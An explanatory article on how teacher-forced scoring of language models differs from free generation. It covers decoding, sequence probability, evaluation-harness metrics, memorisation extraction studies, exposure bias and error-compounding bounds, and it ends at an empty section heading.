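# Teacher-forced scoring of language models: conditioning on the reference answer versus letting the model generate

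## How does a language model produce text, and how is a given answer scored?

Teacher-forced scoring tests a language model on an answer the evaluator already has. The evaluator gives the model a question followed by the correct answer and records the probability the model assigned to each word of that answer. In the more familiar kind of test, the model writes its own answer, which a person or a program then grades. The model performs the same calculation in both tests, but they can give seemingly conflicting results on the same question because the text before each prediction differs. In teacher-forced scoring, that text includes the correct answer up to that point, while in the other test it includes what the model has written so far.

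### Writing one token at a time

A language model assigns probabilities to what might come next in a text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token is often a whole word, while words in other languages are split into more pieces. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy as an example. The title's 12 words become 27 tokens, three of them for "Trägheit".

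Given any run of tokens as its context, the model computes a next-token distribution, meaning one probability for every token in its vocabulary, with all of them adding up to one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first produces a raw score, or logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total,

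$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}},$$

where $u_w$ is the logit of word *w*. This gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

To turn these probabilities into text, a program picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again on the longer context. After "all" is appended, the distribution changes, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The loop continues until the program picks a special token that marks the end of the response. This is called free generation because the model generates the answer itself, with each token depending on the tokens it has already generated. The ordinary loop never revises earlier tokens, so a poor token stays in the context, and the model conditions every later distribution on it just as it would on a good one.

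A decoding scheme is the rule for choosing a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the same model with the same context yields the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. These are usually adjusted first by dividing every logit by a constant τ, called the temperature, before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. A temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally probable. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and samples from them. With *k* = 2, "all" would have a probability of 0.57, "the" 0.43, and the other two words zero.

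People adjust the distribution because both plain methods have drawbacks. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Unadjusted sampling mostly draws sensible tokens, but a large vocabulary contains so many improbable ones that, together, they have enough probability for an odd word to turn up fairly often. The text a model generates depends on the decoding scheme as well as the model, so a grade for free generation always applies to the two together.

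### Scoring an answer the evaluator supplies

An evaluator can score a model against a reference answer, a text known to be correct or otherwise specified, without running the generation loop. A typical language model returns logits for every position in its input, although generation normally needs only those at the last position (see the programming tutorial *Decoding Strategies and Output Control* from Machine Learning Mastery). The logits at earlier positions are also predictions of the next token, and each depends only on the tokens up to that point because information in these models flows from left to right. The evaluator can therefore input the question and the reference answer together, run the network once (one "forward pass"), and get a distribution over the next token at every position. For each token in the reference answer, the evaluator keeps only the probability the model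 gave it.

The model's prediction for each token sits one position before the token itself, and this offset is a common source of bugs. The *Custom Model Backend* guide for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing tool, illustrates it with a small diagram. The prediction for the first answer token is at the last token of the question, the prediction for the second answer token is at the first answer token, and so on. The final answer token never needs to enter the network because no token after it is scored. The program discards the predictions for tokens within the question.

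Multiplying the numbers that remain gives the sequence probability of the answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, a study of how much factual knowledge models hold without expressing it, write it as

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

where *q* is the question, $a_i$ is the *i*-th token of the answer and $a_{<i}$ stands for all the answer tokens before it. These products shrink quickly as answers grow longer, so in practice evaluators work with the log-probability, the logarithm of a probability. It is zero for a certainty and more negative the less probable the token, and the log-probabilities of the tokens simply add up to that of the whole answer.

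A sum still penalises length, since every further token that is less than certain lowers it. Perplexity removes most of that effect. The evaluator averages the log-probabilities over the answer's *n* tokens, reverses the sign and raises *e* to the result, which comes to the same thing as

$$\text{perplexity} = P(a \mid q)^{-1/n}.$$

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model assigns probability 1 to every token. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Gekhman and colleagues use one divided by the perplexity, which is a length-normalised probability.

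Perplexity is also used to score long texts that don't follow a question, and these scores depend heavily on the amount of context. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe a common shortcut for documents longer than a model can take in at once, which is to cut them into windows that do not overlap. This systematically favours models with longer contexts, probably because the first tokens in each window have almost no text before them, and a model with shorter windows has to predict more of these tokens.

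Biderman and colleagues develop lm-evaluation-harness, which separates scoring a given text from grading generated text. Anyone who connects a new model to it must write three functions. The first takes a context and a continuation and returns the continuation's log-probability and whether greedy decoding would have produced it. The second returns the log-probability of a whole text, for computing perplexity. The third generates text until a stopping point and returns it for grading. The first two need access to the model's probabilities, and Biderman and colleagues complain that many commercial interfaces do not provide them. Outside testers of such models have to use generation instead.

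### One short answer, run both ways

Suppose a model is asked who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and the reference answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Each word counts as one token here, though a real model would probably split the surname, and the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose also that the model's most probable first token is "Albert", at 0.45, and that free generation uses greedy decoding.

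| Step | Answer so far, under teacher forcing | Reference token and its probability | Answer so far, under free generation | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | Wilhelm, 0.20 | (empty) | Albert |
| 2 | Wilhelm | Conrad, 0.70 | Albert | Einstein |
| 3 | Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen, 0.99 | Albert Einstein | (end of response) |

At the first step, the contexts are identical, so the model produces the same distribution in both cases and ranks "Albert" above "Wilhelm". Under teacher forcing, the evaluator records the 0.20 for "Wilhelm" and then adds "Wilhelm" to the context. The weak first prediction counts against the model once and doesn't affect later steps. Under free generation, "Albert" enters the context instead, and "Einstein" is the natural continuation, so the model never has to predict "Conrad" or "Röntgen". If the model had generated "Wilhelm" itself, the two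 columns would have continued to match.

Under teacher forcing, this answer has a sequence probability of 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.99, or about 0.14. That corresponds to a log-probability of about −1.98 (natural logarithm) and a perplexity of about 1.9. Under free generation, the model's output is simply graded "wrong".

The 0.99 in the last row is the probability of "Röntgen" after "Wilhelm Conrad", and somebody who could not have said who won the prize might still finish that name. Here "Wilhelm Conrad" is a forced prefix, the part of an answer, conversation or task that the evaluator supplies before the point being scored. How much a forced prefix reveals varies from one token to the next, and in this example it reveals nearly everything by the third.

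A generated answer is harder to grade. If the model had written "W. C. Röntgen" or just "Röntgen", a program that requires an exact match with the reference answer would have marked it wrong. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of language model evaluation, because the same idea can be worded in many acceptable ways and the best automatic judges of whether two wordings agree are themselves language models. Teacher-forced scoring needs no judge, since it computes a score from the probabilities the model gives to the reference answer. But that score covers only the reference wording. It doesn't include the probability of "W. C. Röntgen", so an evaluator who cares about the fact would have to score that wording separately.

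When there are only a few possible answers, all known beforehand, the difficulty mostly goes away. For example, an evaluator can give the model a film review, ask for its sentiment, and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

### Where the name comes from

The procedure was used on people before it was used to test language models. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a game in which a player guesses a text letter by letter. After each miss, the player learns the correct letter and continues from the correct text. In Shannon's example, as Jurafsky and Martin retell it, the player guessed "THE" unaided, had to be told the first three letters of "ROOM", and then guessed the M. Shannon wanted to know how much information a language carries, so it would have been useless to let players continue with texts of their own.

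"Teacher forcing" began as the name of a method for training recurrent neural networks, which feed their own earlier outputs back in as inputs. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave the name to a technique that they said was already in frequent use. The technique replaces the network's actual output with the correct value (the "teacher" signal), where one exists, before the next step of the computation. Today's language models are trained in much the same way. At each position, the training program gives the model the true text so far and takes the negative log-probability of the true next token as the loss. It then adds the true token to the text and moves to the next position, regardless of which token the model rated most likely. The average of this loss over a text is the logarithm of the perplexity. An evaluator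 who computes a teacher-forced score therefore calculates the training loss without updating the network's weights.

A language model in use has no reference text to condition on, so it must continue from its own output. If it was trained only on reference contexts, the resulting mismatch is called exposure bias, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) attributes to this way of training. Errors can also grow along a generated text because earlier mistakes become context for later tokens. This is called compounding error, and *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) describes it as commonly associated with exposure bias.

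Teacher forcing gives each token an exact score that the model's earlier mistakes don't affect, and it takes little compute, but some of the contexts it uses may be ones the model would hardly ever have produced. Free generation measures what the model would write, which is what a user gets, but it mixes together the first error, everything that followed from it, the decoding scheme and the strictness of the grader. Gekhman and colleagues encountered the gap between the two methods when they drew 1,000 answers from each of three models to each of about 1,700 factual questions. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Where the samples lacked the reference answer, the researchers added it by hand and could then compute its probability like that of any other answer.

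## What exactly does a teacher-forced score measure?

The product of the teacher-forced probabilities of all the reference tokens is exactly the probability that the model would write the reference answer unaided when sampling at temperature 1, that is, with its probabilities left as they are. This holds even if the answer never appeared in 1,000 samples and the evaluator had to supply it by hand.

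### Why the product is a chance of generation

This follows from the chain rule of probability. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, so for a two-token answer

$$P(a_1 a_2 \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1).$$

Each further token adds a factor, which is its probability given all the tokens before it. Sampling at temperature 1 draws the first token $a_1$ with probability $P(a_1 \mid q)$. If it draws $a_1$, the context becomes the question followed by $a_1$, the same context the evaluator supplies under teacher forcing. The chance of drawing $a_2$ next is therefore the probability the evaluator recorded for $a_2$, and the same holds for every later token.

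The two contexts diverge in many runs, as they did in the Röntgen example when the model wrote "Albert", but they stay identical in any run that produces the reference answer. The product is the share of such runs. The 0.14 for "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" means that about 14 in 100 sampled answers would begin with those three tokens, which includes longer answers such as "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, in 1901". An evaluator who wants only answers that stop after the name has to multiply by the probability of the end-of-response token too. The product also counts only one way of splitting the text into tokens, and a model can sometimes produce the same words with a different sequence of tokens.

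People sometimes say that teacher forcing ignores a model's own mistakes. That is true of the probability of a single token and false of the product. Every run that fails to write the reference answer must leave it at some first token, so the failures in the Röntgen example add up as follows:

$$0.80 + (0.20 \times 0.30) + (0.20 \times 0.70 \times 0.01) \approx 0.86.$$

The 0.80 is the chance of a wrong first token, the next term is the chance of a right first token and a wrong second one, and the last term covers a wrong token in the surname. They add up to one minus the sequence probability, so the whole-answer score already accounts for every possible wrong token. The score doesn't measure what the model writes after a wrong token, but generation never goes back to correct a token, so nothing written later could restore the exact text. The later text does matter if another wording would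 also have been right.

The argument depends on a fixed writing order. Ordinary language models write from left to right, so only one context counts for each reference token. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill in some of them at each step, in an order that varies from run to run, and each order gives its own product of token probabilities. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that one query cannot reliably give the probability of a text in these models, and they average the products from repeated runs instead.

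### How a decoding scheme changes the product

When a program adjusts the model's distribution before sampling, the raw product is no longer the chance that a user will see the reference answer, but the evaluator can apply the same adjustment to each teacher-forced distribution and multiply the adjusted probabilities. For top-k sampling, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, write the adjusted probability of a token *w* as

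$$P_k(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v \in V_k} e^{u_v}} \text{ if } w \in V_k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $V_k$ is the set of the *k* tokens with the largest logits. This still takes one forward pass and no sampling.

The adjustment never lowers the probability of a reference token inside the set, because it redistributes the probability of the dropped tokens among those that remain. Suppose "Wilhelm", at 0.20, is the model's second choice after "Albert", at 0.45. With *k* = 2, its probability rises to 0.20 / 0.65, or about 0.31. If another name, at 0.25, comes between the two, "Wilhelm" gets zero, which makes the whole product zero however well the model predicts "Conrad" and "Röntgen". The model would then never generate the answer, although the raw teacher-forced score is 0.14 in both cases.

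A limit on output length can have the same effect. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) scored models with teacher forcing on Nepali written in the Latin alphabet, and also had them generate answers of up to 256 tokens. Between 9% and 12% of the reference answers were longer than that, so no model could have reproduced them in full, but teacher forcing scored them as usual. The generation runs also used a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. The teacher-forced scores did not include this penalty.

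Evaluators sometimes have good reason to leave the adjustment out. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) studies how to estimate whether a model's answer is right, and one of its scores comes from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The software kept the models' answers in a fixed format by blocking every token that would break it. Blocking tokens raises the probabilities of the rest, so the probabilities the model would have given without the constraint were computed in a separate teacher-forced pass, which used the model's own finished output as the reference answer.

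### Greedy decoding reproduces the reference only if every token is the top choice

Greedy decoding is top-k sampling with *k* = 1. Only one token remains at each step, with probability 1, so the adjusted product is 1 if every reference token is the model's top choice under teacher forcing and 0 otherwise.

Suppose first that every reference token is the model's top choice given the question and the reference tokens before it. Greedy decoding and teacher forcing both start with only the question as context, so greedy decoding picks $a_1$. Once it has generated the first *i* − 1 reference tokens, its context is the same as under teacher forcing, so it picks $a_i$ next. By induction, it generates the whole reference answer.

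Conversely, suppose greedy decoding produces the reference answer. At step *i*, its context is then the question followed by the first *i* − 1 reference tokens, which is the same context used in teacher forcing. Greedy decoding always picks the top token, so $a_i$ is also the top token under teacher forcing.

Token accuracy is the share of reference tokens that are the model's top choice given the preceding reference tokens. It is 100% exactly when greedy decoding reproduces the reference. Otherwise, the greedy text departs from the reference at the first miss. If the first miss in a 50-token answer is token 37, greedy decoding writes 36 reference tokens and then a different token. The teacher-forced predictions for tokens 38 to 50 are conditioned on contexts that greedy decoding does not reach.

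The proof assumes a single top choice at each step. Two tokens can have exactly the same logit, and a program that generates text may then pick a different token than a program that scores it. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Why does `generate` in `LlamaForCausalLM` give me slightly lower logits than __call__?*, a programmer found that generation and a separate forward pass gave slightly different numbers for the same text. The thread traces the mismatch to a step where two tokens both had a logit of 20.875.

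### The greedy-match flag in lm-evaluation-harness

Because of this result, lm-evaluation-harness can report what greedy decoding would have done without generating any text. Its "loglikelihood" request returns the continuation's log-probability and a true-or-false flag called is_greedy. The flag is true if the top-ranked token at every position of the teacher-forced pass matches the continuation's token. The harness's *LM Base Class* documentation recommends that task writers use this request over the others wherever they can, and that they put the space between context and continuation at the start of the continuation. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a misplaced space can change the tokens, and therefore the score and the flag.

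The harness uses "accuracy" for two different measurements. For a task with one continuation, its *Metrics* page defines "acc" as the flag, so a model scores 1 if greedy decoding would have produced the answer. Multiple-choice tasks make the same request once per option, according to the harness's *Concepts & Architecture* guide, but there "acc" is 1 if the right option has the highest summed log-probability. A model can therefore score 1 even if it would have generated none of the options. Another metric, exact_match_mc, applies the flag to the right option and is usually much stricter.

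Two other details can mislead readers of the raw output. loglikelihood_rolling, the request for scoring a whole text, also returns a flag, but it is always False because the method doesn't compute one. For tasks with a single answer, the harness computes "perplexity" from the average of the summed log-probabilities over answers, without dividing by the number of tokens. For the Röntgen answer on its own, this would give 1 / 0.14, or about 7.2, whereas the per-token perplexity is about 1.9.

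### Four summaries of the same probabilities

The summed log-probability, per-token mean, token accuracy and greedy match all come from the same teacher-forced pass, but they can rank models differently. Suppose two models split an answer into the same three tokens. Model A gives each token a probability of 0.65. Model B gives the first token 0.40 and a rival token 0.55, then gives each of the other two answer tokens 0.99.

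| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.275 | 0.392 |
| Summed log-probability | −1.29 | −0.94 |
| Per-token mean (geometric) | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Token accuracy | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Greedy match | yes | no |

Model B is better for sampling at temperature 1, where it writes the reference answer in about 39% of runs, compared with 27% for Model A. When the same models use greedy decoding, Model A always writes the reference answer and Model B never does.

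The order can also change without fully greedy decoding. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Model B's chance of writing the answer then falls to about 0.345. Model A's rises to at least 0.466, regardless of how the remaining probability is spread over other tokens. An evaluator who knows the temperature users will face can work out which model they would find better, but token accuracy and the raw product alone are not enough to decide.

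Another drawback of token accuracy is that it scores a token with probability 0.51 the same as one with 0.99, and a near miss the same as a very improbable token. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026), which tests a panel of models on reference answers one token at a time, mainly counts a token as a pass if it ranks first. It also tries two alternatives, a rank of five or better and a probability of at least 0.5. Model B's first token would pass only the rank-five test. The probability test is the strictest of the three, because a token with more than half the probability must rank first, while a token that ranks first may have much less than half. All three criteria count as successes the tokens that the supplied prefix makes obvious, which has inflated reported results in work on editing the facts a model has stored.

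*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* found two real models whose scores disagreed in a similar way. It measured teacher-forced likelihood in bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 log-probability of the answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. It measured generation by how much the greedy output overlapped with the reference in short runs of characters and words. The bits-per-byte scores separated every pair of the four models. The overlap scores separated every pair except Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, although these two had the largest likelihood gap among the small models. The length limit and the repetition penalty may also have contributed to the disagreement. The study covers only four models and one test set, so it is weak evidence for how often this happens.

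### What averaging leaves out

The sum and the per-token mean rank models the same way when the models split the reference into the same tokens, because the mean is the sum divided by the same number for each model. They can disagree when the lengths differ. A two-token answer with probability 0.6 on each token has a sequence probability of 0.36, while a ten-token answer with 0.85 on each has about 0.20. Ranking by mean would put the long answer first, although the model would generate the short one more often.

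Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens favours short options. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens prevents this, but EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* points out that it makes the score depend on the tokenizer. Suppose two models both give a text a probability of 0.25, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into four. Their geometric mean probabilities per token are 0.50 and 0.71. Dividing by the length in bytes removes this difference, and EleutherAI's harness reports scores normalised by length in characters or bytes for the same reason. EleutherAI also describes a correction that subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, to measure how much the question raised the answer's probability. This requires one more call to the model.

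A mean also gives little idea of how quickly small chances of sampling a different token add up. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage in which every token has a probability of 0.9. The mean is 0.9, but the sequence probability is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, so a model sampling at temperature 1 would write the passage about once in 190 attempts. At 100 tokens, it would do so about once in 38,000. Yet every token is the model's top choice, so greedy decoding would reproduce the passage perfectly at either length.

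The score also depends on which tokens are averaged. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer field only. For comparison, it also computes the mean over the model's whole output, four-fifths of which is formatting and a longer explanatory field. If each answer token had probability 0.5 and every other token had probability 1, the mean would be 0.5 over the answer but 0.87 over the whole output.

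### Measuring memorised text

Research on memorised training data is usually concerned with exact wording, so the sequence probability directly measures what researchers want to know. The standard test gives the model the first part of a training passage as a forced prefix, decodes greedily, and counts the passage as extractable only if the output exactly matches the rest. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) objected in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that real users can sample and try again. They asked how many attempts it would take to get the passage at least once.

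Let $p_z$ be the probability that one attempt writes the passage, computed from a teacher-forced pass with the decoding scheme applied. An attempt fails with probability $1 - p_z$, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability $(1 - p_z)^n$. To succeed at least once with probability *p*, a user needs $1 - (1 - p_z)^n \geq p$, which rearranges to

$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}.$$

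Their main example comes from Pythia 12B, the largest of a family of open models trained on a public dataset. The researchers supplied 50 tokens of a passage and scored the next 50. The first 36 were the model's top choice. The 37th was its second choice, so greedy decoding took a different token and continued with a different text. When the researchers supplied the true text, the remaining 13 tokens were all the top choice. Token accuracy was 49 out of 50, but the standard test would record a failure. Under top-k sampling with *k* = 40 and a temperature of 1, the model had a 16.2% chance of writing all 50 tokens correctly, so a user would need about six attempts on average. By the formula, four attempts are enough for an even chance and 14 for a 90% chance.

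In another of the paper's examples, the departure from the reference is a factual error. A Wikipedia article about a Japanese handball player places the player at the 1988 Summer Olympics, but greedy decoding produced 1984. Top-k sampling would have reproduced the true passage in about 9% of attempts.

Hayes and colleagues also checked the calculation against actual sampling. They had Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages and used the share of exact matches to estimate the chance of getting the passage at least once. The estimates matched the chances calculated from a single teacher-forced pass per passage. The chain rule needs no experimental confirmation, so the match is mainly evidence that the code applied the decoding scheme correctly, and 1,000 samples provide little information about probabilities far below one in a thousand. The single pass also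 yields a probability for every token, so a researcher can move the boundary between prefix and target by adding up a different set of log-probabilities, whereas greedy decoding would need a new run for each boundary.

Greedy decoding with Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of passages from 10,000 Enron emails in the training data. With enough attempts under top-k sampling, the share reached 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the two figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The greedy test can also overstate how often sampling reproduces a passage. If a passage counts only when the attempts together have at least a 50% chance of reproducing it, Pythia 2.8B needs more than 17 attempts per passage before the sampling rate reaches the greedy rate. Some passages resemble the 50-token example above, in which greedy decoding always succeeds and sampling seldom does.

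Hayes and colleagues also found the disagreement between Model A and Model B in real models. They compared Pythia 1B with GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same dataset. Pythia 1B had the higher greedy rate, but GPT-Neo 1.3B had the higher rate under top-k sampling at every number of attempts, for the same required chance of success. Someone using only the greedy test would have misjudged which model was the greater risk for users who sample.

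The 2025 study of books applied the same calculation to 200 books and 14 models. Cooper and colleagues moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.87 per token. Text the models had not seen scored far below that threshold. In a novel published after the training data for Llama 3.1 ended, no passage reached even $10^{-13}$%, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. A probability of 0.1% is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, even though the model would generate the passage in only about one attempt in a thousand.

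Some books scored far above the threshold. With Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but only 0.12% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. Each window began with 50 tokens of the true text, so these figures alone do not show that the model could write a whole book from its own output. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter* from a prompt containing only the first few words of the first chapter.

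## Why can a model's own errors compound when it generates freely?

A teacher-forced score reflects how likely a model is to depart from the reference answer, but it doesn't measure how well the model writes afterwards. An early mistake affects only one token if the model goes on writing as well as before, but if each mistake makes the next one more likely, the harm grows with the length of the answer.

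### How the problem got its name

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio et al., 2015) describes the problem in networks that write image captions. Because the network sees only correct text in training, a wrong token early in a caption can put it into an internal state that never arose in training. Its predictions may be worse there, and mistakes can multiply quickly. The paper proposes scheduled sampling, in which each training prediction follows either the true previous token or one the network predicted itself, chosen at random. The true token is more likely at first, and the network's own token becomes more likely later, once its predictions are reasonable.

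Scheduled sampling raised the network's BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions in runs of up to four words, from 28.8 to 30.6. A network that trained only on its own tokens scored 11.2. It is unclear how much of the gain came from practice at handling mistakes, because the score also rose, to 29.2, in a control that drew the substitute tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. Those tokens seldom resembled the network's real mistakes.

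Later in 2015, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues coined the term exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They also criticized scheduled sampling for keeping the same target token at each position whatever the network has written. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again. Ranzato and colleagues instead began with teacher forcing and gradually switched to grading the complete texts the network generated.

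Schmidt disputes the diagnosis. By the chain rule, maximising the probability of a training text requires teacher forcing, and a large enough model could match the training distribution this way. Schmidt therefore treats exposure bias as a failure to generalise, judged by some standard other than likelihood, and the proposed remedies as ways to prevent overfitting. The control with random tokens fits this account, since noise unrelated to the network's own mistakes also helped.

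### Text generation as imitation

Researchers had already studied the same problem in machines that learn to act by watching an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's recorded action in each situation. But the learner's own actions determine which situations it meets next, so a mistake can lead to one the expert never faced. For example, a driver who never leaves the middle of the road doesn't show how to get back from the verge. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that this can make errors compound, with a bound on the total loss that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell also tested alternatives to behaviour cloning on a racing game and Mario Bros.

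*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies the analysis to language models by matching the terms one by one.

| Imitation learning | Language generation |
|---|---|
| State (the situation) | Context |
| Action | Next token |
| Learner's policy | Language model |
| Expert | Source of the reference text |
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher forcing |
| Acting without the expert | Free generation |

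Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let a learner play games, asked an expert for the right action in every situation the learner reached, and retrained on all the data collected so far. This works if an expert is available to label unfamiliar situations. It is harder for text because finding the best next word after an arbitrary wrong beginning is generally intractable, as Ranzato and colleagues point out.

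### The quadratic bound

Arora and colleagues start from a teacher-forced quantity. Let *T* be the number of tokens in a text, *o* the source of the reference text and *p* the model. At step *t*, they compare the two next-token distributions in a context *c* that the source wrote:

$$\varepsilon_t = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim o}\left[\sum_w o(w \mid c)\,\log\frac{o(w \mid c)}{p(w \mid c)}\right].$$

The sum in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim o}$ means an average over contexts from the source, and ε is the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all *T* steps. The regret $\mathcal{R}$ is the sum of the same divergences when the model writes the contexts itself. Arora and colleagues then have

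$$T\varepsilon \leq \mathcal{R} \leq T^2\varepsilon.$$

The lower end describes a model that is exactly as accurate in its own contexts as in the reference ones. Arora and colleagues assume this as a baseline, but a model could also drift into contexts where it is more accurate. The upper end is the worst case. They measured near-quadratic error growth in a small GPT-2 model.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the worst case with a simpler kind of error. Let ε now be the chance that the learner chooses wrongly in a situation the expert would have reached. The learner makes its first mistake at step *t* with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If every later step is also wrong, it makes *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes in total. Averaging over when the first mistake happens gives an expected number of mistakes of at most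 *T*²ε, and never more than *T*. The bound grows with *T*² because there are *T* chances to make a first mistake, and each can lead to up to *T* wrong steps.

A model that can get back on track after an error produces far fewer wrong tokens than one that can't. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests modeling generation as switching between on-track and off-track states, with some chance of getting back on track at each step. The table gives the expected number of wrong tokens for an error chance of 0.001 per token.

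| Assumption | 20-token answer | 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| No compounding (*T*ε) | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Off track after a mistake, with a 5% chance per token of returning | 0.16 | 9.4 |
| Off track for good after a mistake | 0.21 | 107 |
| Upper bound (*T*²ε) | 0.4 | 250 |

The long answer has 25 times as many tokens as the short one, but without recovery it has about 500 times as many wrong tokens. All four rows have the same teacher-forced error rate, because teacher forcing returns the model to the reference after every token. An evaluator who knows only that rate can't tell which row applies.

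Ross and colleagues show that the quadratic growth can really occur. They cite a sequence prediction example by Kääriäinen in which a learner with error rate ε makes

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

mistakes on average, or about 92 in 500 steps when ε is 0.001. This equals the result for a two-state process in which the chance of returning is the same as the chance of an error, as when a learner copies its previous output and only a second slip undoes the first. Ross and colleagues also prove a linear bound for tasks in which an expert could repair any mistake within a few steps. That bound requires a low error rate in the situations the learner itself creates, and a teacher-forced score doesn't measure this.

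The proof of the upper bound also assumes that ε is at least as large as the chance of a wrong choice, an assumption that can fail for language. Suppose the source writes "big" and "large" equally often in some context and the model writes "big" 52% of the time. The model's choices are then off by two in every hundred, but the divergence is only about 0.0008 nats. *T*²ε therefore indicates roughly how badly errors could compound, but Arora and colleagues' version of it is not a strict limit for every model.

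### What a small teacher-forced divergence rules out

The same divergence also supports a more reassuring calculation. By the chain rule, the logarithm of the ratio between the source's probability of a whole text and the model's is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum over texts from the source gives

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t = T\varepsilon,$$

where *P* is the source's distribution over whole texts and *Q* is the model's when it samples at temperature 1. This is an exact equality, and *Q* includes everything the model writes after its mistakes. Teacher forcing can limit what happens in contexts it never visits because probabilities add up to one. If the model often strayed into texts the source would never write, it would have less probability left for the source's texts, and the teacher-forced score would be worse.

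Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this divergence into a limit on behaviour:

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest possible gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. At 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token text has a total divergence of 0.5 nats, so the distance is at most 0.5. If 2% of the source's texts contain a false date, at most 52% of the model's do. For a 20-token text, the distance is at most 0.1, and the model's share is at most 12%. The limit grows with the square root of the length and reaches 1 at 2,000 tokens, where it has no effect because the distance can never exceed 1.

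This is consistent with the quadratic bound because Pinsker's inequality limits the share of answers that go wrong, while the quadratic bound limits the expected number of wrong tokens, and an answer can go wrong near its start. Suppose each question has a single correct text and the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.999, which is a divergence of about 0.001 nats per token. The chance of leaving that text within 500 tokens is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, which is below Pinsker's limit of 50%. If the model never recovers, those 39% of answers contain all of the 107 expected wrong tokens in the table, an average of about 271 each.

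An evaluator can seldom use this limit directly, because perplexity combines the divergence with the source's own unpredictability, and for ordinary text nobody knows how to separate the two. The limit also applies only to unadjusted sampling, and it can be loose. For "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", which has a sequence probability of 0.14, Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to 0.99, while the true distance is 0.86.

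### When training removes the effect of length

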